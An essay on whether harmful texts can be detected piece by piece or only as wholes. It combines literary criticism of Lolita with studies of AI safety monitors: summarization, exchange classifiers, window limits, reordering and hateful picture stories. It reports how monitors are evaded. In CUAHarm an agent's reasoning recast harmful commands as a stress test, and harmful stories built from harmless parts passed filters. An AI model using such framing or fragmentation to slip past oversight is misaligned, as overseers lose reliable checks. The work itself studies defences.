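Booth thought that Nabokov took a serious risk by giving Humbert "full and unlimited control of the rhetorical resources". The most skilful readers will resist Humbert from the start because his style exposes him, but many others will take Humbert's view to be closer to Nabokov's than Nabokov intended. Booth doubted that Humbert's remorse late in the novel could correct this impression, because the novel dramatises his supposed happiness at length but only states his repentance, though powerfully. Booth reports that the critic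 Lionel Trilling couldn't accept the remorse as genuine.

Chatman disagrees about the narrator, Humbert, whom he considers a terrible man but a reliable witness who does his best to report what happened. He finds that the torment of the last chapters casts "a sad verity" over the whole book. *Orality and Social Memory in Vladimir Nabokov's Lolita* offers a third reading, in which the ending is the culmination of Humbert's attempts to persuade and the confession is his best piece of rhetoric.

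Counting alarming sentences couldn't settle which of these readings is right, because Humbert's praise of his own happiness would read the same in a book that defended him. But checking only the last chapter for remorse would also mean judging the novel by one part. Booth objects that the remorse takes up much less of the novel than the self-defence does. A story's framing and resolution can support opposite readings, so someone has to weigh one against the other.

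Judging a whole story also means separating the attitude it invites from the one its readers adopt. In 1958 the editor of *The New Republic* attacked *Lolita* as if it defended Humbert's behaviour. Booth replied that the editor was wrong about the book, but wished he could believe that the editor was also wrong about its likely effect on most readers. A critic can consider only the attitude a story invites, but a company that runs a chatbot also has to consider how the story is likely to affect its readers.

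### The argument and its opponents

The case for judging the whole can now be stated in three lines.

1. The attitude a story invites towards the conduct it depicts is a property of the whole text.
2. Some harms consist in inviting a bad attitude, such as trust in a false cure or contempt for a group of people.
3. Therefore, verdicts on the parts, each reached without the others, can't settle whether a story is harmful in this way.

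The tablets story supports the first premise. Every sentence in both versions passes the safety check, yet the two versions invite opposite attitudes to stopping treatment. No rule for combining the sentence verdicts can distinguish the versions, because its input is the same for both.

The second premise covers only "some" harms because many don't depend on the story's attitude toward what it depicts. A working recipe for a nerve agent is just as usable in a novel that condemns the chemist. A policy may also forbid certain depictions however they are framed, as most services do with sexual content about children. The argument doesn't apply in those cases.

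Designers of streaming guards can dispute either premise. They may reject the first, arguing that the attitude a story invites nearly always shows in particular sentences, or they may argue, as Na does, that the second covers few real cases.

Chatman, whose concepts are central to this argument, rejects the second premise. He writes that our moral fibre "cannot really be 'seduced' by wily implied authors", because readers accept a fictional world aesthetically, not ethically. A non-believer can read Dante without becoming a Catholic. A review of Gaut's 2007 book *Art, Emotion and Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a milder objection, suggesting that narrative art can teach us how things look from an ethical perspective without teaching that the perspective is correct. Both objections are plausible for adults who have chosen to read a serious novel, but weaker for an anxious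 patient reading a chatbot's story about someone with the same illness, who may take it as information. Booth's evidence that fiction can mislead is thin. It includes a friend who used Aldous Huxley's satires as pornography throughout his adolescence, which shows that readers can miss a frame but not that they absorb its values. Only experiments on readers can show how often they adopt the attitudes a story invites.

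The moderate autonomists James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean, Carroll's main opponents in the debate over art, can accept both premises. They deny that a moral flaw in a work is also an aesthetic flaw, and the argument does not concern aesthetic flaws.

People who favour a running record can accept both premises and the conclusion. The conclusion rules out judging parts in isolation, but a monitor with good notes on the earlier chapters isn't judging the last chapter in isolation. To show that a judge needs the complete text, one would also have to show that any summary loses something the verdict depends on. *Lolita* gives some reason to think so, because a summary would include Humbert's repentance but might not preserve how little space it takes up, or how the style undermines his self-defence. One line of notes would be enough to judge the tablets story, however.

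### If readers disagree

Critics still disagree about what *Lolita* endorses after decades of study, so a filter is unlikely to get it right in a second. Readers also disagree about much simpler texts. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three people annotated 200 very short stories. The average rank correlation between each annotator's ratings and the median of the other two was 0.48 for how much narrative structure a story had and only 0.24 for whether it was logical, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In one story a boy goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and then looks for something else he can afford. One annotator thought this made sense because he might still have his everyday cash, while another called it impossible.

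One reply is that disagreement doesn't make every answer equally good. For this reason, Klauk and colleagues add to Carroll's account the condition that the text must justify a reader's feeling that the story is complete by answering the questions its plot raises. A reader can therefore be mistaken about closure, and in the same way *The New Republic*'s editor could be mistaken about endorsement.

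Some disputes also disappear when the question is more precise. William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, narrated by fifteen characters, follows a family's journey to bury the mother. The plot reaches a conclusion for the widower, who wants new teeth and a new wife. His daughter hopes to end a pregnancy, and the novel leaves open whether she succeeds. Two people who disagree about whether the novel has closure may be thinking of different characters. Judges will probably agree more if they are asked which actions a story presents approvingly, and by which characters, than if they are asked whether the story is "harmful".

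*Lolita* is also an unusual test case, famous partly because it divides careful readers. Propaganda that divided its readers this way would be ineffective. The stories most likely to spread an attitude are those whose invitation is plain to nearly everyone who finishes them, like the version of the tablets story in which the doctor apologises. Booth's worry about the careless reader remains, since that reader may adopt an attitude the work was meant to expose. A filter also still has to allow or block the difficult cases, even when the work is ambiguous.

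### If single sentences give the frame away

The other, more practical objection is that frames may leave traces in individual lines, which a local classifier could learn to look for. The two versions of the tablets story differ by one line, and the remark about the moon landings is enough to make readers distrust its narrator. Booth himself calls style one of the main sources of insight into an author's values, "from word to word and line to line".

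A sentence-by-sentence check could find many of these traces, but a trace means little without the events it refers to. "His doctor admitted that she had been wrong" is harmless in a story where she misremembered a birthday. A classifier that flagged every apology by a doctor would block a lot of ordinary fiction, and one that ignored them all would miss the apology in a story where it is dangerous. Booth makes the related point that a reader can infer some of the implied author's qualities from tone, but the major ones also depend on "the hard facts of action and character".

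Explicit signals are also easy to fake. Booth calls a work insincere if its apparently reliable narrator claims values that the work's structure as a whole never supports. Suppose the harmful version of the tablets story had one more sentence at the end, "Of course, nobody should stop their medicine without asking a doctor." A local classifier that gave credit for responsible statements would rate this version safer, although its events still show a patient who ignored his doctor and was right.

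The objection is strongest as a claim about frequency. Most people who write stories with a harmful message are probably not subtle, and many will state the moral outright somewhere in the text. Researchers could count how often they do.

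## The case for keeping a running record

People who favour a running record want to keep judging small pieces, but with a record of what came before. A single stored line, such as "patient has stopped his heart tablets", could be enough for a guard to detect the danger in the doctor's apology.

After each piece $w_i$, such a monitor updates its record, $r_i = u(r_{i-1}, w_i)$, and then scores the next piece together with that record, $g(w_{i+1}, r_i)$. The monitor is a local classifier if the record is always empty, and it reads the full prefix if the record holds every earlier word. Most proposals fall in between. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, keeps a compact record of a chat session that tracks how far the subject has drifted, how much information has been disclosed and whether the model's refusals are softening.

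Anthropic and OpenAI already use monitors with a memory, and their designs differ mainly in how much they keep and for how long.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer for its users. A user who asks it to click a button on a website could be a developer testing an interface, or could be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. Each request looks the same in both cases. A classifier that scores requests one by one will give them all low scores, so counting a user's high scores won't reveal the click farm.

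In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's answer in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first summarises each interaction (the user's input and Claude's output). An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, which the model can reduce to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user seemed to want, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

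In the second stage, the model can read hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. Four hundred clicks on the same advert would stand out in such a report. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions, and that level determines which reports go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that a report looks bad, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Confirmed abuse can lead to a warning or a ban.

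The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Sumers and colleagues told the model to flag anything overtly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically mention.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared the summaries with the originals and rated 96% as accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% as complete enough. These figures apply only to the first stage. The second-stage reports involve more inference, and Sumers and colleagues say that, in their experience, these reports were highly reliable. The deployment hadn't yet severely tested that reliability, because the worst behaviour they found outside known testers was a small amount of advertising spam.

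### Reading the answer with the question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that checked only Claude's output. Further testing showed that harm could pass both when it was clear only from reading the prompt and output together.

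*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, each time in the context of the conversation so far. Its running record is the full conversation, so it loses no detail to summarising.

Reading everything in context took 50% more compute than the earlier safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues made up for this with a two-stage cascade. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. It can tolerate many false alarms because a flag only leads to a second look. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers Claude already produces internally while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to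 the second stage, which combines the probe's score with its own.

| System | Computing cost relative to earlier design | Real traffic refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger improvement when it compares the final version with the first published system. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall in refusals had nothing to do with context.

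The first two rows of the table are the better evidence for keeping a record. With context, refusals and breaches both fell by about half, which suggests that a memory can reduce false alarms as well as misses. But there were few breaches (13 for the earlier design and two for the exchange classifier), and some of the gain may have come from size, because the exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

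The training of the probe also deals with a problem that the tablets story raises. Its labels cover entire exchanges, so two exchanges can begin identically and have opposite labels, just as the story's two versions share four sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared part towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

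where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ is a constant. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight. It can therefore pass the four shared sentences without penalty and raise its score only at the doctor's apology. The averaging makes this harder, because the apology is itself only about 16 tokens long and the story then ends.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

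An exchange classifier can't connect warning signs in one conversation with a dangerous request made days later in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces safety summaries for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long to consider it.

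ChatGPT itself reads the notes, which gives it more options than a filter that can only block or allow. If someone has written about wanting to die and later asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines, the model can withhold details, try to calm the situation or point the person to help.

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from ChatGPT's default model at the time improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

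OpenAI reports only these improvements, not absolute rates, but the 50% figure limits how high the original pass rate could have been. It was at most 67% if the increase was relative, or 50% if the increase was in percentage points. Either way, the previous system failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests. These cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be different. The gains reflect both new training and the notes, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

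The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality average could still include many flawed notes, for example if about two-thirds were perfect and a third scored only 3. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

### An outside test of summarising

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's hierarchical summarization method on their own benchmark, CUAHarm. They gave agents 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and had language models monitor them. The basic monitor could read the task's instruction and the agent's written reasoning. It judged the agent's actions as they happened and called the task malicious if it flagged any of them.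 On average, these monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved the result by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger of two monitors. That is at most about five more of the 52 tasks caught if the 13% is relative, or about seven if it is in percentage points.

The 77% that Tian and colleagues call accuracy is actually recall, because every task was malicious. They also had harmless versions of the tasks, which they used to test one agent. Running the monitors on those would have given a false-positive rate.

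The results also show that earlier material can mislead a monitor. When a monitor based on Claude 4 Sonnet saw only the agents' actions, it caught an average of 68% of the tasks. When it also saw the instruction and the reasoning, it caught 76%. In one task, an agent copied pictures into a folder so that someone could smuggle them out later. The monitor classified this as harmless from the commands alone, and detected the plan only when it could also read the instruction and reasoning. In another task, the agent overloaded a processor and shut the machine down. A monitor caught the harm from the commands, but after reading the agent's reasoning it classified the actions as a legitimate stress test. The reasoning had framed the actions for the monitor much as a narrator frames events for a reader. A running record can mislead a monitor in the same way whenever the party under suspicion supplies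 part of it.

However, CUAHarm doesn't refute Anthropic's claims. Most of its runs finished within ten steps, and a single instruction stated the aim, whereas Anthropic built its method to find patterns across hundreds of interactions, none of which reveals the aim. The benchmark does show that judging actions is harder than judging text. The same Claude 4 Sonnet monitor caught 94% of common malicious prompts, such as requests for fake news, where one answer usually contains all the evidence.

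### What a summary leaves out

A record is sufficient only if it keeps every difference that could later affect whether the text is harmful. Suppose two openings, $a$ and $b$, leave the same record, so that $r(a) = r(b)$. Then $g(w, r(a)) = g(w, r(b))$ for any next piece $w$, and the monitor must treat the two texts alike from then on. If the same ending makes one text harmful and the other harmless, the monitor will misjudge one of them.

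Notes like these easily lose differences in viewpoint and tone. The opening of the tablets story might become "man stops heart tablets, walks daily, feels better" whether it is told straight or by the uncle with the theory about the moon landings. The doctor's apology would then get the same score in both versions. OpenAI's notes are factual by design, and Anthropic's summaries cover intentions and outcomes, so neither has an obvious place for a narrator's attitude.

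Anthropic's second-stage report groups a user's activity by type, which can also obscure the order of events. If a patient talked about giving up treatment and a chatbot told stories praising that choice, a grouped report might include both without making clear which came first. The order could show whether the chatbot introduced the idea or went along with it.

A summariser also has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter, as a first-time reader of "Eveline" does. Even two levels of summary could therefore miss the harm from the chatbot that tells an anxious patient a new story every evening. An accurate note on any one evening might be "short story about an illness, written at the user's request". After three months the second stage would have ninety such notes and no sign of a common moral, because a story's moral reaches that stage only if the first-stage summary includes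 it. Evidence of a click farm, by contrast, survives summarising because each interaction is only a click, and hundreds of repetitions make up for a few bad summaries.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic runs its summaries alongside ordinary classifiers, so whatever the summaries leave out doesn't weaken those classifiers. Designers can also tell the summariser to record who is telling a story and what happens to the character who took the risk, which would take a line or two. That works for known patterns. The explosives case suggests that a model can note things outside its instructions, but that case involved buying components for explosives, which is alarming in itself, unlike a story about a man who walks to the harbour.

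The most convincing reply is that a summary only has to tell a reviewer where to look. The final verdict can then rest on the original, provided someone has kept it. This is why Anthropic's reports cite particular interactions. When the material is short enough, a monitor can skip summaries and read the original directly, as the exchange classifier and Leng and colleagues' monitor for hateful picture stories do. Guard models for agents can also read a run's full history. The disagreement with those who want to judge the whole work is then mostly about when to give the verdict.

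### The privacy cost of memory

A company that judges each message separately can delete it right away. Some business customers had contracts on those terms, known as zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering them for its most capable models and began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

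Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI responded to the same concern with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the kind of activity involved.

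Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it "is not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. Customers still have to store the data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, as The Stack reported, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts rather than with Anthropic. Flags go to the customer's staff, with no need for human review by Anthropic.

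These designs answer much of the objection about employees reading confidential text, but some exceptions remain. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incident handling among the remaining challenges, according to the summary of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

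The arrangements are for businesses, and a person who confides in a chatbot about suicide is more likely to be using a consumer account than a business one. Anthropic already retained conversations on its consumer plans, and OpenAI may keep even a "temporary" ChatGPT conversation for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

For that person, a safety summary could be less intrusive than a full log, because it is short and OpenAI eventually deletes it. But it also singles out the most sensitive thing the person said and carries it into later conversations. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access controls to summaries as to the originals, which is a sensible minimum. Still, a mistaken note is harder to dispute than a flagged sentence, because it may affect the answers without the user knowing it exists. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether users can read or correct these notes.

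## Are there harms that no part contains?

If checks on small pieces would catch the same harms, a company has little reason to use a monitor with a memory, which takes more computing time and reduces privacy. A short proof shows that one simple kind of piece-by-piece filter can't catch all the harms that such a monitor can. The proof doesn't settle whether a detector does better when it has the whole text, and experiments on that question give mixed results.

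### What a two-sentence window misses

Write $A$ for "he stops the tablets", $B$ for "he recovers" and $x$ for a neutral sentence, such as one about the weather. The text $xAxxBx$ suggests that stopping the tablets cured him, while $xBxxAx$ suggests only that he stopped once he was well. A classifier whose two-sentence window slides along one sentence at a time receives these pieces:

| Text | Two-sentence windows |
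|---|---|
| $xAxxBx$ | $xA$, $Ax$, $xx$, $xB$, $Bx$ |
| $xBxxAx$ | $xB$, $Bx$, $xx$, $xA$, $Ax$ |

Both rows contain the same five windows, so the worst-piece rule gives both texts the same score. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would still receive the same input.

The proof belongs to formal language theory, where a "language" is a set of permitted strings. The texts that such a filter passes form a strictly local language, which is the set of all texts that contain no forbidden window. This description goes back to a 1971 book by Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) gives an equivalent description. For windows of $k$ sentences, let $s$ be any passage of $k-1$ sentences. If the filter passes both $u_1 s v_1$ and $u_2 s v_2$, it must also pass $u_1 s v_2$, because every window in the new text occurs in one of the other two.

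A filter that checks two adjacent sentences at a time can't always block a harmful story without also blocking a harmless one. In one harmless three-sentence story, a man stops his tablets, it rains all week, and he collapses. In another, he has an operation, it rains all week, and he recovers. A filter that passes both must also pass the story in which he stops his tablets, it rains all week, and he recovers, because each pair of adjacent sentences in it appears in one of the harmless stories.

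Real texts don't repeat the same neutral sentence, but the proof needs only a small change to cover them. If one passage has $A$ in the middle, another has $B$ in the middle, and both begin and end with neutral sentences, then swapping the passages changes only the window at the join, which contains only neutral sentences. The worst-piece score stays the same unless the window at the join scores highest in either order.

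A four-sentence window would contain both $A$ and $B$, so it could tell the original pair apart. But an author can always put more text between two events, and novelists often do. As *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages* (2011) notes, strictly locally testable languages form an infinite hierarchy ordered by window width. Each wider window allows filters that were impossible before, but no width covers every case.

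A different aggregation rule helps with accumulation but not with order. *On Separation by Locally Testable and Locally Threshold Testable Languages* (2013) defines two more powerful kinds of rule. The first can use which short windows occur anywhere in a text, so it could block a novel that contains both a drug's name and a schedule for cutting the dose, while passing novels that contain only one of them. The second can also count how often each window occurs, up to a limit, so it could block the third story with the same explicit moral. Neither can distinguish $xAxxBx$ from $xBxxAx$, because each window occurs once in both texts, and both begin and end with $x$. An average or a running total of the window scores would also be the same for both texts.

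However, a filter can tell the two texts apart by storing a single note that he has stopped the tablets, because $B$ comes after the note in one text and before it in the other. The window proof therefore applies only to filters with no memory.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient fifty stories, and each has an independent 2% chance of persuading him to give up his treatment. The chance that at least one succeeds is

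$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

No single story comes near the 50% threshold, so the worst-piece rule passes them all. But after thirty-five stories, the combined risk is above 50%.

The 64% figure assumes that the stories' effects are independent. The total risk is only 2% if every story would persuade the same patients, but 100% if no two stories would persuade the same patient. The fifty scores are the same in each case, so a filter can't work out the total from them without knowing how the stories' effects are related.

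Combining the scores also requires accuracy at the low end of the scale. If the true risk per story is 0.2%, the total over fifty stories is about 10%. A worst-piece filter only has to be accurate near its threshold, so its developers have little reason to check whether a score of 2% should have been 0.2%. The scores may also measure the wrong thing. Combining fifty of OpenAI's moderation scores, for example, would at best estimate the chance that at least one story belongs to a forbidden category, not the chance that the patient will stop his treatment.

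### When no prefix settles the verdict

In 1985 the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published a definition that helps explain the difficulty with endings. They defined a "safety property" as a requirement that a program can only break at a definite point, after which nothing it does can repair the damage. The program's execution up to that point is a bad prefix. Some rules about text work the same way. Once a chatbot has printed a stranger's credit card number, no later sentence can take it back, so a streaming guard can stop the answer there regardless of how it would have ended.

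A rule about what a finished story recommends is different, because no prefix can settle the verdict while a later sentence could still redeem or spoil the story. Even after the doctor's apology in the tablets story, one more sentence could put Martin in hospital. After his collapse, another could reveal that he had tripped over a rope and that his heart was fine.

Even a guard that reads the whole story so far and judges it perfectly can act too early or too late. While harmful and harmless endings are both still possible, no stopping point is right for all of them. Cutting the story short may not make it safe either, because readers can supply the missing ending themselves.

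A service can avoid this by holding a text back until it is finished and checked, which makes the reader wait. A judge could then read the whole text but might still miss how the parts fit together.

### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test in ordinary prose that closely resembles the window proof. Their benchmark, MontageLie, is named after the film technique of rearranging shots to create new meaning, and contains 1,303 items based on literary works and television scripts that come with summaries. For each item, a language model retold the events of the summary in the wrong order, as though they had happened in that order. In one true account, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the reordered version, she goes out with John first, so Mike's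 violence seems to be a reaction and some of the blame shifts to Amy.

Each item has four false versions, ranging from an easy one that reverses 80–90% of the pairs of events to a very hard one that reverses only 5–15%. Two people checked a sample of 200 and found that, at every level of difficulty, at least 96% of the versions had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact. The detectors scored how faithfully each retelling matched its source, which averaged about 4,200 words.

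| Detector | What it checks | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Single facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole retelling | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Single facts and the order of events | 65.3% |

FactScore breaks a text into short factual claims and checks each against the source. Every claim in a false version is true, so this method could do little better than chance. FactScore and the best whole-text judge both used GPT-4o mini, so most of the 14-point gap between them probably comes from checking claims separately instead of judging the text as a whole.

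AlignScore's slightly above-chance result doesn't show that a sentence checker can detect order. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, reached 54%, so the false versions must differ slightly from the true ones in their wording. That difference may also explain AlignScore's result.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It divides a text's facts into events, which have an order, and descriptions, which don't. After checking each fact, it sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the retelling. It then calculates

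$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \, S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Take a retelling with eight events and two descriptions, all true, but with 40% of the event pairs reversed. Checking the facts alone gives a perfect score of 1. DoveScore gives $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68$.

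DoveScore scored nearly 15 points higher than FactScore but only one point higher than the whole-text judge, and on the hardest versions it did slightly worse than that judge (57.9% against 58.6%). The result still supports the idea of a running record, since DoveScore works from a list of short notes and did as well overall as the same model reading the complete retelling. This is probably because the notes kept the order of events. The list can also show a reviewer which events are out of place.

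Even the best of these scores is poor, since a detector at 65% ranks a false version above a true one about a third of the time. However, the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better, since the average in the Qwen family rose from 51% for the smallest model to 63% for the largest. A stronger model would not fix FactScore's failure, because it would only confirm more reliably that each fact is true.

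MontageLie also gives its detectors an accurate account to compare with the text, which a safety filter rarely has. A filter that checks a chatbot's story about a patient has no record of what "really" happened, so it has to detect the false implication from general knowledge.

### Hateful stories made of ordinary pictures

A reordered plot summary is misleading, but few people would call it dangerous. Leng and colleagues study picture stories that convey hate, which almost every moderation policy forbids. Their test set has 969 hateful picture sequences and 990 benign ones. Two annotators labelled each generated hateful sequence by what it conveyed as a whole. They agreed 95.2% of the time, and a third annotator settled disagreements.

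The benign sets came from the same three image generators, in the same two languages and three visual styles, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a drawing style. The matching isn't perfect. In one pair, the benign version changes a hunter's closing remark but also replaces him with a park ranger, so a detector might have relied on a detail in one picture rather than on the story.

An early test of five commercial image generators suggests that these stories easily pass ordinary safeguards. Researchers made 4,950 attempts to produce hateful stories, requesting one picture at a time. Depending on the generator, only 2.2% to 6.2% of the attempts ended in a refusal or an error, and annotators judged 80% to 99% of the completed stories hateful. The two generators with the lowest rates of hateful stories scored low mostly because they garbled Chinese text in the pictures, and they were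 no safer than the others in English. The generators had the earlier requests in their context, so a failure to look beyond a single picture can't fully explain the results.

The tests of separate detectors show the same thing more clearly. In the results below, each detector received all the pictures in a set as one combined image.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0% | 0% |
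| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked directly | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing the story first | 80.2% | 0.3% |

The first three are dedicated safety models, and the other two rows show a general-purpose model from Google. Giving that model the pictures separately, in order, barely changed the result of asking it directly (67.5% recall). Every detector received the whole story, so a short window can't explain any of these failures. More likely, the dedicated models had learned to detect single pictures that are hateful in themselves. Asking the Google model to describe the story before judging it raised recall by 13.5 points and reduced false alarms, so when asked directly, the model had missed connections it was able to describe.

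Training can also close much of the gap. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, improved its recall from 25.9% to 78.9% after training on 200 hateful and 200 benign sets. However, its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 5.9%, and some of the test sets were new versions of stories used in training.

The monitor that reads a user's accumulated requests appears to do far better, with 97.3% recall, but on a much smaller test of 110 hateful and 110 benign sequences of written requests. It was also given the plot in words, whereas the other detectors had to infer it from pictures. In a harder version on the full test set, the user supplied the first picture and wrote requests for the rest. The monitor caught 92.6% of the hateful stories and raised no false alarms.

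This monitor also avoids the problem of endings. A user has to ask for the last picture before the generator draws it, so the monitor can read the ending in time to block it. A guard on a story that a chatbot makes up as it goes along can't read the ending in advance.

A picture and a question can combine in a similar way. *Compositional Unalignment* gives the example of a photograph of a fire paired with a question from someone who feels very cold and wants to know the warmest spot to put their hands. On a public set of such pairs, two small open models gave safe answers 26% and 13% of the time. After training on 1,400 examples, they reached 70% and 74%. That gain may be fragile, because in the same audit, changing the models' internal activity could undo most of it.

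### False conclusions from true posts

Readers can also form false beliefs by connecting separate news reports. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether language models draw false or unsupported conclusions from true social media posts. In one case, some posts reported that a police officer was at the scene when an attack began, and others reported his death. A model concluded that he was the attack's first victim, though the posts didn't establish this.

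The researchers prepared feeds for 1,090 rumours about six news events, using only true material that they selected and arranged to suggest each rumour. They tested fourteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and twelve accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Another model then reviewed each feed along with reports from five models that had read it. It still accepted between 58% and 70% of the rumours, perhaps because five reports based on the same posts looked like independent confirmation.

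A second experiment examined whether the false belief came from any one post. From each of 223 feeds that had already fooled a reference model, Hu, He and colleagues removed the post that most increased belief in the rumour when a model read it alone. This reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in an average of 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. They also inserted the persuasive posts into ordinary coverage of the same event, but this did not consistently make the rumour more believable. A single post could therefore influence belief, but its effect depended on the posts around it.

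Newer models have the same weakness with pictures. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used unaltered video frames with accurate captions, chosen to suggest 544 false claims. Six commercial models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5, accepted the claims 62% of the time on average. They accepted fewer than 1% without pictures, and about 8% with frames sampled at regular intervals from the same videos, whether those frames were in chronological or random order. Most of the effect may therefore come from the choice of frames rather than their order, but the study doesn't separate the two because it didn't test the chosen frames in shuffled order.

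Hu, Wei and colleagues also tested the same detector, a version of Claude, on different amounts of each feed. When it checked single pictures for signs of manipulation, its AUC-ROC was 50.9%, and adding the captions made no difference. With the full sequence, it reached 63.0%. This is unusually direct evidence that seeing the whole sequence helps, although it comes from only 42 misleading feeds about sports training, and the researchers warn that the detector may have used the timestamps. The practical benefit was small, since at the chosen threshold the full-sequence detector caught 21% of the misleading feeds and flagged 9.5% of the harmless ones.

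Hu, He and colleagues tried to remedy this with a monitor that still labels one post at a time but combines the labels differently. It starts from a particular claim and labels each post as establishing the claim, merely suggesting it, counting against it or having no bearing on it. The monitor raises an alarm when the feed strongly promotes the claim but no single post establishes it. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of ordinary feeds in chronological order.

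A harder comparison used feeds that promoted true claims in the same style. The monitor found a post that established the claim in only 39% of these feeds, so it would probably raise false alarms for most of the others. Its warnings improved the decisions of all four models tested, by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But even in the setting with the better results, where fictional names replaced the real ones, the models were correct 68% to 77% of the time. About two-thirds of the claims were rumours, and "uncertain" counted as a correct answer to a rumour, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%.

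The monitor also has to know which claim to test. That requirement is reasonable when a user asks whether a rumour is true, but a filter checking a novel would first have to work out which claims the novel implies.

### How often it happens

Researchers created the misleading and hateful examples specifically for these tests. One picture story that is hateful as a whole but contains no hateful picture is enough to refute the claim that harm always lies in some part. But examples created for a test can't show how often such harm occurs, so they don't refute Na's premise that a harmful response usually contains the evidence of its own harm. The recall figures have the same limitation, because they describe performance on stories that researchers designed to have harmless parts.

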